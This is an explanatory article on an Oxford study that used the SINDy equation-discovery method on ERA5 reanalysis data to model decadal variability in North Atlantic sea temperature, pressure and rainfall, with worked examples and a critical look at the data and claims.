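# The Oxford study that used AI equation discovery to model North Atlantic climate

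## What did the Oxford team find, and what was the question?

The surface waters of the North Atlantic stay warm for ten years or more and then cool, and air pressure and rainfall over the ocean also vary over similar periods. In August 2026, four scientists at British institutions published three linked equations for these slow changes, one each for sea surface temperature, air pressure and rainfall.

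Climate modellers usually start from the laws of physics, but in *New insights into decadal climate variability in the North Atlantic*, Nicoll, Christensen and colleagues (2026) started from data. They used an algorithm called SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics) to search for a compact equation that fits monthly records from January 1950 to December 2022. The records come from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a forecast model.

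When the team ran the chosen equations for 50,000 simulated years, all three quantities varied over decades, with a marked cycle of about 20 years that also appears, with varying clarity, in the observed records. The equations reproduced slower swings of 50 to 70 years in sea temperature poorly, which the team attributes to the short data record. Terms that multiply rainfall by sea temperature or by air pressure kept appearing in different versions of the equations, and the team takes this as a sign that rain helps connect the ocean with the atmosphere.

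### Sea temperature, air pressure and rain

Atlantic Multidecadal Variability (AMV) refers to slow swings in the surface temperature of the North Atlantic relative to the global average. These swings typically take 30 to 70 years, according to the National Centre for Atmospheric Science's *Why are Atlantic sea temperatures changing*. Warm water supplies energy to developing storms, so the AMV affects how many hurricanes form in the Atlantic. It also shifts the belt of heavy tropical rain near the equator. When the North Atlantic is warm, the belt tends to sit further north and bring more rain to the Sahel, the dry country along the southern edge of the Sahara, which is more prone to drought when the ocean is cool. Summer weather in Europe and North America also varies with the AMV. *North Atlantic Sea Surface Temperature Variability*, a review of the field by He, Patrizio and colleagues (2026),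 also links the AMV to heat waves and wildfire risk.

Air pressure is usually high around the Azores, west of Portugal, and low around Iceland. The difference between them rises and falls, and this variation is called the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO). Sir Gilbert Walker discovered it in the 1920s. A larger difference than usual (a positive NAO) strengthens the westerly winds and sends more storms across the ocean, according to the Met Office's *North Atlantic Oscillation*. Northern Europe and the eastern United States then tend to have mild, wet winters, while southern Europe is drier. In a negative phase the westerlies weaken, and northern Europe is more likely to have a cold, calm, dry winter. During a strongly positive spell in March 2026, the Met Office expected, in *Deep Dive*, that a run of Atlantic lows would cross Britain within a week, with gusts of 60 to 70 mph in north-west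 Scotland and the most rain in the west.

The NAO can weaken or change sign within weeks. But one phase has sometimes prevailed for about a decade, as the National Centre for Atmospheric Science notes in *How do the North Atlantic Oscillation and East Atlantic Pattern shape our weather*. The Oxford study is about these long spells.

Rainfall over the North Atlantic depends on both patterns. A positive NAO brings more rain around Iceland and less around the Azores, and a warmer sea makes more moist air rise, which produces more rain. Rain may also affect the sea and the air in turn, since water vapour releases heat as it condenses and fresh water dilutes the salty sea surface. Nicoll and colleagues gave rainfall its own equation to allow for that possibility.

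### Anomalies, indices and rates of change

Sea temperature rises every summer and falls every winter, and this seasonal swing would hide the slower changes. Climate scientists therefore work with anomalies. An anomaly is the difference between a measured value and the long-term average for that time of year. If the North Atlantic averages 20.0 °C in March and is 20.4 °C one March, the anomaly is +0.4 °C.

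An index reduces a region to one number per month. For the AMV, the team averages the temperature anomalies from the equator to 60°N and from 80°W to the Greenwich meridian, then subtracts the average for the world's oceans between 60°S and 60°N. If the North Atlantic is 0.4 °C above normal and the world's oceans are 0.3 °C above normal, the difference is 0.1 °C. The subtraction removes most of the warming that the whole world shares. The NAO index is the pressure anomaly around the Azores minus the pressure anomaly around Iceland. The rainfall index is the average rainfall anomaly between 15°N and 75°N, from 60°W to Greenwich. The team divides each index by its standard deviation, a measure of how far it typically strays from its average. This turns degrees, pascals and metres of rain into unitless numbers of similar size, which appear in the equations as A (the AMV), N (the NAO) and P (precipitation).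 N = 1 means that the pressure difference is one standard deviation above normal.

The tendency of an index A, written dA/dt, is the rate at which it is changing at a given moment. A differential equation gives this tendency as a formula in the present values of the variables. To compute a future from the formula, you start with today's values, work out how fast each is changing, move each one forward by a month at that rate, and repeat. The Oxford equations are coupled, meaning that the tendency of each index depends on the other indices too.

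He and colleagues begin their review with about the simplest differential equation one can write for sea temperature:

C dT/dt = −λT + F

T is the temperature anomaly of the upper ocean. C is the heat needed to warm that layer by one degree, λ is the rate at which the sea loses heat to the air for each degree of anomaly, and F is the heating or cooling from passing weather. When F is zero, the anomaly fades, and about 37% of it is left after a time C/λ. C is proportional to the depth of the layer, so an anomaly that extends through 500 metres of water lasts ten times as long as one confined to the top 50 metres. If F is random, with each week's weather unrelated to the last, the sea accumulates the heating and cooling, and its temperature varies far more slowly than the weather does.

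### Why forecasts years ahead are conceivable

Ocean temperature is partly predictable years in advance, even though individual storms are not. Today's temperature anomaly contains some information about the anomaly a year or several years from now.

Ocean currents may extend that memory. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm water north near the surface. On the way, the water becomes denser as it cools and evaporation makes it saltier, so it sinks and spreads back south several kilometres down, as the Met Office describes in *What is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation?*. The AMOC moves 17 million cubic metres of water a second, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*. Winds that accompany the NAO change how much heat the far northern Atlantic loses, which changes how much water sinks there. In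 climate models, the AMOC responds to this after a delay. A stronger AMOC then brings more heat north. If the real ocean works the same way, past winds partly determine sea temperatures over the next decade.

Forecasting centres already use this slowness. The *Global Annual to Decadal Climate Update 2026-2035* (2026) from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) draws on 250 simulations that 13 institutes ran with full climate models, which divide the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid. The simulations give a 75% chance that the AMV will be positive on average over 2026–2030, and the WMO has medium confidence in that figure. It measures the AMV as the northern Atlantic minus the southern Atlantic, so its values are not interchangeable with A. The WMO expects a wetter Sahel in 2026, probably because of the warm North Atlantic, but with low confidence. It also has low confidence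 in its NAO forecast for the coming winters, and it cannot measure its skill at forecasting winter rainfall over the oceans because it lacks observations.

Nicoll and colleagues set out to reduce this kind of model to three numbers that evolve together. They reason that if such a small system can reproduce the main behaviour of a large one, it should also have some power to predict. It would take very little computing time to run, and a person could read its equations.

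### The open question

The Oxford team asked how the AMV and the NAO influence each other over decades. It is fairly clear, at least, that the NAO affects the AMV. The strong winds of a positive NAO first cool the subpolar Atlantic by drawing heat out of the water and pushing cold surface water south. Over the following years, the same winds may strengthen the AMOC and so warm the same region. Because the short-term and long-term effects have opposite signs, a simple correlation between the two indices can hide both.

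The influence of the sea on the air is harder to establish. He and colleagues write that researchers have often considered the winds' response to sea temperature outside the tropics small compared with the atmosphere's own variability, although numerous studies have detected it. Many researchers also long treated the NAO as close to random from year to year. More recent forecasts using large sets of simulations show some predictability, from seasons to a decade ahead, so a slow influence from the ocean is possible. Nicoll and colleagues call the two-way interactions "still highly contested", and specialists disagree on whether currents, random weather or outside influences such as pollution mainly drive the AMV.

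The measurements cover too short a period to settle this. In 73 years, a cycle of 30 to 70 years repeats only one to two and a half times, which is very little evidence for a regular pattern. Continuous observation of the AMOC began only in 2004. Climate models can supply thousands of simulated years, but He and colleagues report that the models differ widely in how changes in the AMOC and the AMV follow one another.

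Earlier studies had found signs that rain over the North Atlantic affects the saltiness of the sea, and that the heat it releases affects the NAO. But nobody had a full account of how sea temperature, pressure and rain affect one another. With SINDy, the team could supply records of all three and a list of possible terms, then see which terms the algorithm kept, without deciding in advance how the three were related.

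### Publication and claims

Andrew Nicoll, a doctoral student in Oxford's Department of Physics, led the study. His co-authors are Hannah Christensen, a professor in the same department, Chris Huntingford of the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology, and Doug Smith of the Met Office Hadley Centre. The journal *Earth System Dynamics* opened their preprint to public discussion on 30 December 2025.

The journal lists two referees for *New insights into decadal climate variability in the North Atlantic*, the minimum under Earth System Dynamics' *Guidelines for editors*, which recommend three. One was Stéphane Vannitsem, whose research on the North Atlantic the paper cites. The other, who was anonymous, "thoroughly enjoyed" the manuscript and was surprised that such a small model could generate realistic variations. They suggested comparing it with a benchmark, such as a persistence forecast (which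 assumes that the present state will continue) or a linear inverse model (which combines linear equations with random forcing). The published version includes the comparison with persistence and leaves the linear inverse model to future work. After minor revisions, the editor, Andrey Gritsun, accepted the paper on 26 July 2026, and it appeared on 7 August.

The paper appeared as a highlight paper, a label journal editors give to articles of particular interest, according to EGU's *Highlight articles*. The label does not involve a further check on the results. In their statement, the editors praised equation discovery as "a powerful scientific method to study climate variability" and cited the paper as proof that machine learning need not be a black box, a system that gives answers without showing how it got them.

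Oxford announced the study on 7 October. In *Using AI-Discovered Equations to Study Climate Variability*, MacLeod wrote that the three equations are simple, come directly from observational data, and capture the decadal variability in those data. She reported that they had skill in predicting statistics of the AMV and of rainfall several years to a decade ahead, on records from 1900 to 1939 that were not used to build them. She did not claim this skill for the NAO. She also emphasised the 20-year cycle, which emerged although the team had fitted the equations only to month-to-month changes, and a new hypothesis that the NAO's response to sea temperature depends on whether rainfall is above or below normal.

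MacLeod was fairly careful about practical use. She wrote that such equations, given the right starting conditions, could help forecasters judge whether the next ten years will bring more or less rain to the North Atlantic and the continents on either side. Nicoll and colleagues went further in the short summary that accompanies the paper, writing that the models can predict rainfall over the ocean and nearby regions such as Europe "over coming decades". Their forecast tests extend only ten years ahead, and the equations have one rainfall value for the whole region, with no separate value for Europe.

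The boldest claim is Christensen's statement in the announcement that "our ML tools are now revealing new scientific knowledge". She added that the team would spend the coming months checking the model's predictions against observations. The paper is more cautious. Nicoll and colleagues write that the equations "do not in themselves distinguish cause and effect", and that their proposed mechanisms agree with existing theory but still need proof.

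## How does an algorithm find equations in data?

SINDy is a form of regression, the standard statistical method for fitting a formula to data. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, presented it as a way to recover differential equations from measurements. SINDy starts with a record of a system and a list of possible terms. It calculates how much of each term to include to best account for the system's changes, then drops the terms with small coefficients. The method assumes that only a few terms matter, which Brunton and colleagues say is true of many physical systems.

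Equation-searching programs before SINDy assembled formulas from simple pieces and improved them by a process modelled on evolution, which took too much computing for large systems. SINDy is much faster because its list of possible terms is fixed, but this also means it cannot find a term that isn't on the list.

### A weight on a spring

Imagine a weight that bounces on a spring while friction gradually slows it. Let x be its distance from its resting point in metres, and v its velocity in metres per second. Suppose the true equation for the velocity, which the algorithm does not have, is

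dv/dt = −x − 0.2v

The spring pulls the weight back towards its resting point (−x), and friction opposes its motion (−0.2v).

SINDy needs x, v and the tendency of v at many moments. Instruments rarely measure tendencies, so you calculate them from successive readings. About one second after release, the velocity goes from −0.72 to −0.80 in 0.2 seconds. Dividing the change of −0.08 by 0.2 gives a tendency of −0.4.

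Next you choose the candidate library, which here contains x, v and x². The x² term is a wrong guess. The table gives the terms' values at six moments. The readings are rounded to one decimal place, so each contains a small error.

| Time (s) | x | v | x² | Tendency of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.36 | −0.4 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
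| 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.01 | −0.2 |

The regression looks for three coefficients, one each for x, v and x². When you multiply each column by its coefficient and add the results, the total should come as close as possible to the last column, meaning that the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. The answer is

dv/dt ≈ −0.97x − 0.18v − 0.01x²

The last step removes weak terms. A cut-off of 0.1 removes x², and a second regression on x and v alone gives −0.97x − 0.18v, which is close to the true equation even though the readings were rough.

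With a cut-off of 0.2, the friction term disappears too. The equation becomes dv/dt = −0.94x, which describes a weight that bounces for ever. The choice of cut-off matters a lot because a term with a small coefficient can still have a large effect in the long run.

Brunton and colleagues ran a similar test on a damped oscillator with two variables, x and y. Their library had 21 terms for each equation, covering every combination of x and y up to fifth order. In each equation, SINDy set 19 of the 21 coefficients to exactly zero. For the rate of change of x, it found −0.1015x + 2.0027y, where the true coefficients are −0.1 and 2.

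### The matrix form

A matrix is a table of numbers, and the whole procedure fits into one matrix equation:

Ẋ = Θ(X) Ξ

Ẋ holds the tendencies, with one row per moment and one column per variable. Θ(X) is the library, with one row per moment and one column per candidate term. Ξ holds the unknown coefficients, with one row per term and one column per equation. In the spring example, Θ(X) is the six-by-three block of numbers under x, v and x². For the North Atlantic, Ẋ has 876 rows (one per month) and three columns, Θ(X) has 876 rows and ten columns, and Ξ has ten rows and three columns. Because there are far more rows than terms, no set of coefficients fits every row exactly, so the regression finds the best compromise.

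Once you have the tendencies, the order of the rows doesn't matter. SINDy fits each month's change separately and never checks whether the equations follow the record when you run them forward for decades. According to *A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes* (Delahunt and Kutz, 2021), when the data are noisy, several different sets of terms can fit the tendencies well but give different results when run forward.

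### A test with known equations

The best-known demonstration of SINDy uses three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a much simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The system is chaotic. Two simulations that start almost identically soon separate, although both keep circling the same two-winged pattern, called an attractor.

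Brunton and colleagues simulated these equations for 100 units of time in steps of 0.001, which gave them about 100,000 snapshots. Their library contained every combination of x, y and z up to the fifth power, or 56 terms per equation and 168 in all. SINDy found the seven terms that belong in the true equations and estimated their coefficients to within 0.03%.

They then added random noise to the tendencies. With moderate noise, SINDy still chose the right seven terms and estimated the coefficient of 28 as 27.998. A simulation with the recovered equations eventually left the true path, as it must in a chaotic system, but it stayed on the same attractor. When the noise was too strong, SINDy started choosing wrong terms before the coefficients became very inaccurate, so believable coefficients are weak evidence that the terms are right.

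This was a much easier problem than the North Atlantic. The noise affected only the tendencies, not x, y and z themselves. The data covered more than a hundred circuits of the attractor, whereas 73 years of climate records cover fewer than four 20-year cycles. The team could also compare the result with the true equations, which nobody has for the ocean.

### The Oxford settings

Nicoll and colleagues first replaced each monthly value of A, N and P with a 12-month running average, to remove fast changes and make the fit more stable. Their library has a constant, the three variables, their squares and their products, so the full equation for sea temperature would be

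dA/dt = a + b₁A + b₂N + b₃P + c₁A² + c₂N² + c₃P² + c₄AN + c₅AP + c₆NP

The equations for N and P have the same form with different coefficients. Each equation has ten terms, for a total of 30. Adding cubic terms would have doubled the total to 60. The team left them out because the record is short and more terms would raise the risk of overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the record that will not recur.

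The products let the effect of one variable depend on another. If c₆ is negative, for example, the term c₆NP makes a positive NAO cool the sea when rainfall is above normal and warm it when rainfall is below normal.

To keep a few unusual months from dominating the result, the team resampled the data. They drew months at random from the record, allowing repeats, to make 1,000 slightly different datasets. They fitted equations to each dataset and took the median, or middle value, of the 1,000 estimates of each coefficient. If a term's coefficient is zero in more than half of the fits, its median is zero and the term drops out.

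The team did this with samples equal to 25%, 50% and 75% of the record, or 219, 438 and 657 months. A fourth version used the whole record without resampling. They repeated all four with about 200 values of a setting called λ (lambda), which controls how readily the algorithm discards terms. This gave 800 fits, most of which combine 1,000 regressions. After the team discarded duplicates and models with no terms, 344 models remained, each with one to 30 terms. The team later compared these models and chose one with 26 terms for its main analysis.

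Resampling probably makes the coefficients look more certain than they are. Two consecutive 12-month averages share 11 of their 12 months, so neighbouring rows are nearly the same. A random draw that misses one row will usually include a nearly identical one, so the 1,000 datasets are much alike. The record contains only 73 non-overlapping 12-month averages. Drawing whole blocks of several years would have been a harder test. Nicoll and colleagues used blocks when they assessed their forecasts, but they do not describe doing so for the fitting. All 344 models also come from the same 73 years, so a term that appears in most of them has not passed hundreds of independent tests.

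### Penalty or cut-off

There are two common ways to remove terms. A method called LASSO adds a penalty to the regression. Instead of making only the squared errors as small as possible, it minimises

error + λ × (sum of the sizes of all the coefficients, ignoring their signs)

Every coefficient now has a cost, so LASSO shrinks them all, and the weakest become exactly zero.

The other way is a hard cut-off, as in the spring example. You run an ordinary regression, delete every term whose coefficient is smaller than λ, refit the remaining terms, and repeat until nothing changes. The surviving coefficients keep their full size. Brunton and colleagues thought LASSO worked well with noisy tendencies, but offered the cut-off as an alternative because LASSO can be slow on very large datasets.

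For the spring, a cut-off of 0.1 leaves coefficients of −0.97 and −0.18. A LASSO penalty that took 0.1 off the size of each would leave −0.87 and −0.08, so friction would look less than half as strong. (In practice the reduction varies from term to term, depending on how closely the columns of the library resemble each other.)

It is unclear which method produced the Oxford equations. Nicoll and colleagues write that they used LASSO, with λ as the strength of its penalty, but they also write that a coefficient becomes zero if it is smaller than λ, which is the rule for a cut-off. The published equations look more like the product of a cut-off, because LASSO often leaves a few coefficients close to zero, whereas the smallest coefficient is 0.62 in the ten-term model, 0.52 in the 16-term model and 0.11 in the 26-term model. Three models are too few to be sure. If the team did use LASSO, the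 real interactions may be stronger than the published coefficients imply.

The scale of λ is also unclear. The team tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005. The printed coefficients give changes per decade. Converted to changes per month, they would be 120 times smaller, and the largest in the 26-term model would be about 0.017. A cut-off would then delete every term by the time λ reached 0.02, far too soon to produce 344 different models. The team presumably applied λ on some other scale, so anyone who wants to repeat the fit will need the published code as well as the paper.

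Both methods use the size of a term's coefficient to measure its importance, which can be misleading. Delahunt and Kutz give the example of a variable x that stays near 10. Since x² is then near 100, it needs a coefficient only a tenth as large as that of x to have the same effect, so the algorithm removes x² first.

The Oxford fit may have a bias of this kind in favour of rainfall and pressure. According to the paper, the team scaled each index to a standard deviation of 1 and then smoothed it with a 12-month average. This smoothing hardly changes the slow AMV, but it greatly shrinks an index that jumps about from month to month. If the months were unrelated, the standard deviation would fall from 1 to about 0.29. When N and P are both around 0.3, their product is around 0.09, so NP needs a coefficient about ten times as large as that of A to have the same effect. Unless the team rescaled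 the indices after smoothing, the large coefficients on AP and NP are partly a result of the units, which may help explain why those terms survived in so many models.

### When SINDy finds the true equations

SINDy can recover the true equations if you measure the right variables, put the right terms in the library, and have enough clean data. It produces equations even when these conditions fail.

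If you recorded only the position x of the weight on the spring, no formula in x alone could give the correct dx/dt. The weight passes each point both on the way up and on the way down, so the same x occurs with opposite signs of dx/dt. A regression on the six readings in the table still gives dx/dt = −0.16x, which describes a weight that returns slowly to its resting point without bouncing.

An equation can also fit the data well and still misrepresent the mechanism. Brunton and colleagues applied SINDy to a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder, reduced to three variables. The true equations contain products such as xz. But once the flow settles into a regular pattern, z stays equal to x² + y², so xz has the same value as the cubic term x(x² + y²). When the data came only from the settled flow, SINDy returned cubic terms in x and y. It found the correct products only when the data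 also included the period before the flow settled.

Something similar could happen in the North Atlantic, because the AMOC is not one of the three variables. If it affects sea temperature, that effect can enter the equations only through terms in A, N and P. The equations also use only present values, so they cannot easily represent an ocean that responds to the wind years later. Some versions of SINDy add past values as extra variables, but the Oxford team did not do this.

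The library can be too large as well as too small. In another of Brunton and colleagues' tests, SINDy correctly identified a simple system of three variables when the library stopped at squares or cubes. It failed when the library included fourth and fifth powers, because combinations of the higher powers could imitate the true terms.

Closely related variables cause the same problem. If rainfall always decreased exactly as the pressure difference rose, so that P = −N, then NP would equal −N², and no amount of data could show which term belonged in the equation. Delahunt and Kutz point out that with noisy data, this can happen even when terms are only roughly interchangeable. A model with apparently wrong terms may then be almost equivalent to the true one. It can still make good predictions, but you can no longer infer the physics from its individual terms.

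Noise causes the largest errors when you calculate tendencies. If each velocity reading for the spring could be wrong by 0.02, the difference between two readings could be wrong by 0.04. Dividing by 0.2 seconds turns this into an error of 0.2, half the size of the tendency. Smoothing reduces the error but also flattens peaks, which makes the tendencies look smaller than they are.

Even the 12-month averages leave a lot of noise. Subtracting one average from the next cancels the 11 months they share and leaves the difference between two individual months a year apart, divided by 12. So a single stormy month can still have a large effect on a tendency.

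A storm that cools the sea leaves it cooler for some time afterwards, so weather is more than measurement error, but the Oxford equations have no random term for such events. In the public discussion of the preprint by Nicoll and colleagues, the anonymous referee wrote that such equations typically leave a large part of the rates of change unexplained, and was unsure how much the annual averaging would reduce it. The team replied in the published paper that some of the nonlinear terms may implicitly capture these missing processes. If so, those terms partly represent the weather, and it is risky to treat each one as a separate physical mechanism.

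### Versions for noisy data

SINDy is now a family of methods, according to *Open-Source Dynamical Systems Research, with a Side of (Francis) Bacon* (Stevens-Haas, 2025), and much of the work on it concerns noise. The original version worked on data from the Lorenz system when the standard deviation of the noise was about 12% of that of the data.

Delahunt and Kutz combined several improvements to SINDy. Their program fits the equations to many subsets of the data and takes median coefficients, much as the Oxford team did. It also runs each model forward and compares the result with the original record. If deleting a term makes the simulation worse, the program can restore the term, which basic SINDy never does. On the Lorenz system, the program chose the right terms even when the noise was three times as large as the signal. Median coefficient errors were 1–3% with 50% noise, 6–8% with 100%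 noise and 23–25% with 300% noise. Nicoll and colleagues also ran their models forward, but only after the fitting, to help choose among them.

Another approach, weak SINDy, compares the total change over a stretch of time with the total that the equation predicts. This avoids calculating tendencies, and many of the random errors cancel. The software for it is still changing. Van 't Hoff, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, who build simplified models of the effects of supersonic aircraft, reran their analysis with version 2.0.0 of pySINDy, a free software package for the method. Their numbers changed and weak SINDy became more stable, but their main conclusions stayed much the same.

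Chaos itself seems to be less of an obstacle. Zhang and Kaptanoglu's *Large-scale benchmarking for system identification methods* compared four fitting algorithms and weak SINDy on many systems and found that performance hardly depended on how chaotic a system was. For the North Atlantic, the short, noisy record is probably a bigger problem than the climate's irregular behaviour.

Some newer versions add neural networks. In *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification*, Ding (2026) trained one network to estimate the error in each measurement and subtract it. A second network, called an autoencoder, then looked for new variables that would make the equations simple, since a system with simple laws can look complicated if you measure the wrong quantities. On the Lorenz system, the method recovered readable equations and estimated the noise accurately. Like Delahunt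 and Kutz, Ding tested the method on a system with known equations and artificial noise. It may do less well on 73 years of climate data, where much of the noise is real weather.

### Is this artificial intelligence?

In the short summary of their paper, Nicoll and colleagues write that they used artificial intelligence, while the journal's editors prefer the term machine learning. An earlier article by team members Huntingford and Nicoll, with other colleagues, also uses the broader term, AI, in its title, *Potential for equation discovery with AI in the climate sciences* (2025).

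The method can fairly be called machine learning, because the algorithm learns the coefficients from data and determines which terms to drop. It can also be called AI if all machine learning counts as AI, but the Oxford fit uses no neural network or language model and does not reason about the climate. The scientists chose the three indices, the smoothing, the list of terms, the range of λ and the way to pick the final model.

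The anonymous referee didn't mention AI, and described the method as "quadratic regression in the spirit of" a 2005 paper by Kravtsov, Kondrashov and Ghil, combined with several criteria for choosing a model. In the referee's view, the Oxford equations differ from earlier data-driven models mainly in being nonlinear and having no random forcing.

The comparison with quadratic regression suits the 26-term model especially well. Unlike ordinary regression, SINDy removes terms, but it removed only four of this model's 30 candidates, compared with 161 of 168 in the Lorenz test.

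## What data went in, and how far can they be trusted?

MacLeod's statement that the equations came "directly from observational data" is roughly true of the sea temperatures and air pressures, but most of the rainfall figures came from a weather model.

All the data used to fit the equations come from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Nicoll and colleagues treat it as their observational "truth" (the quotation marks are theirs).

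### How ERA5 reconstructs past weather

ERA5 estimates the state of the atmosphere for every hour, on a worldwide grid of points about 31 km apart. *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that repeats every 12 hours. A short forecast from the previous round provides a first guess of the weather. The system compares this guess with measurements from the 12-hour period, then adjusts the weather model's starting conditions until its run fits the measurements as well as possible, allowing for errors in both the guess and the measurements. The adjusted run goes into the record, and a short forecast from it starts the next round.

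Suppose a forecast gives a first guess of 1,000 hectopascals for the pressure, with a typical error of 2, and a ship measures 1,004, with a typical error of 1. Each value is weighted by the inverse square of its error, so the ship's reading gets four times the weight of the forecast, and the best estimate is (1,000 + 4 × 1,004) / 5 = 1,003.2. Where there are no measurements nearby, the forecast is used unchanged.

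The result is a complete set of maps, but the mixture of measurement and model varies with the place, the date and the quantity. ECMWF used the same 2016 version of its forecast model for the whole period, so model upgrades cannot create false changes in climate, though changes in the measurements still can. If new instruments shift the estimates slightly when they are introduced, the shift can look like a slow change in the ocean or the weather. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues (2020), in a conference abstract also titled *The ERA5 Global Reanalysis*, note that the lack of satellite data before the 1970s makes 1950–1978 harder to reconstruct.

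ERA5 includes ten parallel versions of its reconstruction, and the spread between them gives a rough estimate of the likely error. That spread probably understates the error, according to the Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*. The Oxford regression treats every ERA5 value as exact.

### Three indices of unequal quality

| Index | Region | Calculation | Source of the quantity in ERA5 |
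|---|---|---|---|
| A (AMV) | 0–60°N, 80°W–0° | Sea temperature anomaly minus the average for the world's oceans, 60°S–60°N | Separate sea temperature datasets |
| N (NAO) | Azores: 36–40°N, 28–20°W. Iceland: 63–70°N, 25–16°W | Azores pressure anomaly minus Iceland pressure anomaly | Measurements combined with the forecast model |
| P (rainfall) | 15–75°N, 60°W–0° | Average rainfall anomaly | Forecast model alone until 2010 |

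All three indices average zero over 1950–2022, because the team measures the anomalies against that whole period.

ERA5 imports complete maps of sea temperature from outside datasets rather than calculating them, so its forecast model has little effect on the AMV index. But the index also depends on temperatures outside the Atlantic. If an El Niño warms the Pacific enough to raise the world average by 0.1 °C, the temperature difference behind A falls by 0.1 °C even though the Atlantic has not changed. Subtracting the world average also doesn't remove warming or cooling that is stronger in the Atlantic than elsewhere, such as the effect of regional air pollution.

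The NAO index is probably reliable too, since ERA5 uses surface pressure measurements. The team took the index's two pressure regions from a study of winter forecasts but used all 12 months, so N also includes the seasons when the NAO matters less for European weather.

The team does not subtract a global average from the rainfall data or describe any other correction for a trend before the fit. Any long-term drift in ERA5's North Atlantic rainfall therefore stays in P, whether it comes from the climate or from changes in the measurements.

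### Most of the rainfall is modelled

According to Nicoll and colleagues, ERA5 took in no rainfall measurements before 2010, which leaves 60 of the 73 years without them. For those years, the forecast model calculated rain from its estimates of where moist air rises and how much vapour condenses. The location of the rain is fairly reliable, because measurements of pressure and wind steer the model's weather, and a storm in the right place will usually bring rain to the right place. The amount is much less certain. Rainfall measurements probably did little to improve the estimates over the open ocean even after 2010, since those described in Hersbach and colleagues' overview of ERA5 come from ground-based radars and gauges.

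The Global Precipitation Climatology Project (GPCP) provides a check on ERA5's rainfall because it estimates rainfall from gauges and satellites. Over the team's North Atlantic region, monthly rainfall anomalies in ERA5 and GPCP have a correlation of 0.4 for 1982–2020, so either record accounts for only about 16% (0.4 squared) of the variation in the other.

ERA5 does better worldwide, where Hersbach and colleagues report a global-mean correlation of 77% with GPCP's monthly rainfall, up from 67% for ERA5's predecessor. The two comparisons may not use the same method, but the North Atlantic average is probably hard to get right. The NAO has opposite effects on rain around Iceland and around the Azores, and these partly cancel in the regional average. This leaves a small difference between two larger changes, so a modest error in either can have a large effect on the index.

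GPCP also has errors. The microwave measurements it uses to estimate rain over the oceans come from a succession of satellites and begin only in August 1987, more than five years into the comparison, according to documentation by Konrad, Schröder and colleagues. The 0.4 correlation is for single months. Yearly averages might agree better, because some random errors would cancel, but the paper gives no correlation for the smoothed data that went into SINDy.

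The paper reports a much higher correlation, 0.89, between the rainfall in ERA5 and in ERA-20C, an older ECMWF reanalysis, for 1950–2010. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because ERA-20C uses a 2012 version of the same forecast model, and for nearly all of that period neither reanalysis used rainfall measurements. If the model produces too much rain over warm water, for instance, both will contain the same error and still agree.

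The high correlation suggests that the two datasets are similar enough for the team to fit equations to one and test them on the other. It also makes the rainfall terms harder to interpret. The only weather measurements in ERA-20C are surface pressure and winds over the sea. With those, a record of sea temperature and the forecast model, it reproduces about 79% of the variation in ERA5's rainfall index (0.89 squared). So P may largely be a product of the same pressures and sea temperatures that determine N and A. It can still add information, since a full map of pressure contains far more than the single number N. But when a rainfall term improves the fit, the reason may be that P reflects winds or temperatures that the other two indices miss, rather than the effect of rain itself.

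Random errors in the rainfall data would mostly weaken the rainfall terms. A systematic error would be more serious, because the equations could then reflect both how the real atmosphere produces rain and how ECMWF's model does.

Nicoll and colleagues chose ERA5 because it gives a consistent record from 1950, long enough to show changes over decades. GPCP begins in 1979 and would have left them with 44 years, or about two 20-year cycles. That is a good reason to use ERA5 for the main fit. A second fit with GPCP rainfall over the shorter period could have tested whether the rainfall terms remain, but they do not report one.

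### Training, validation and test years

The team split the data into three parts. They used SINDy to fit equations to the training data, used the validation data to help choose among the resulting models, and checked the chosen model's forecasts against the test data.

| Use | Years | Reanalysis | Number of 20-year cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1950–2022 | ERA5 | 3.65 |
| Validation | 1940–1949 | ERA-20C | 0.5 |
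| Test | 1900–1939 | ERA-20C | 2 |

The team trained on the later years because satellites and a denser network of other measurements make ERA5 more accurate than ERA-20C. They limited validation to 10 of the 50 earlier years to leave as many as possible for testing, so the validation data cover only half of a 20-year cycle. The validation years also include the Second World War, which probably reduced the number of weather reports from ships.

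The paper once refers to an "ERA5 validation set", but its description of the data lists ERA-20C as the source for 1940–1949. ECMWF offers ERA5 data from 1940, so either is possible, but the explicit description is more likely to be right.

The paper also does not say which long-term average and standard deviation the team used for the 1900–1949 indices. This could affect the results, because the equations contain constants and squares. If the ocean was 0.2 units cooler on average in the early period, an index measured against the 1950–2022 average would include that difference, but measuring against the early period's own average would remove it. The same equations would then give different forecasts from the two versions of the index.

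The equations were not fitted to the test years, but those years are not fully independent of the training data. Rainfall in both periods comes from versions of one forecast model, so a good rainfall forecast for 1900–1939 shows that the equations match the modelled rainfall for those years. It is much harder to check whether they match the rain that actually fell.

### What the 12-month average does

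After the 12-month smoothing, each monthly change in an index is one-twelfth of the difference between two months a year apart. If the pressure index is 0.3 in January 1990 and 1.5 in January 1991, the smoothed index rises by 1.2 / 12 = 0.1, whatever happened in the months between. SINDy fits its equations to changes like these.

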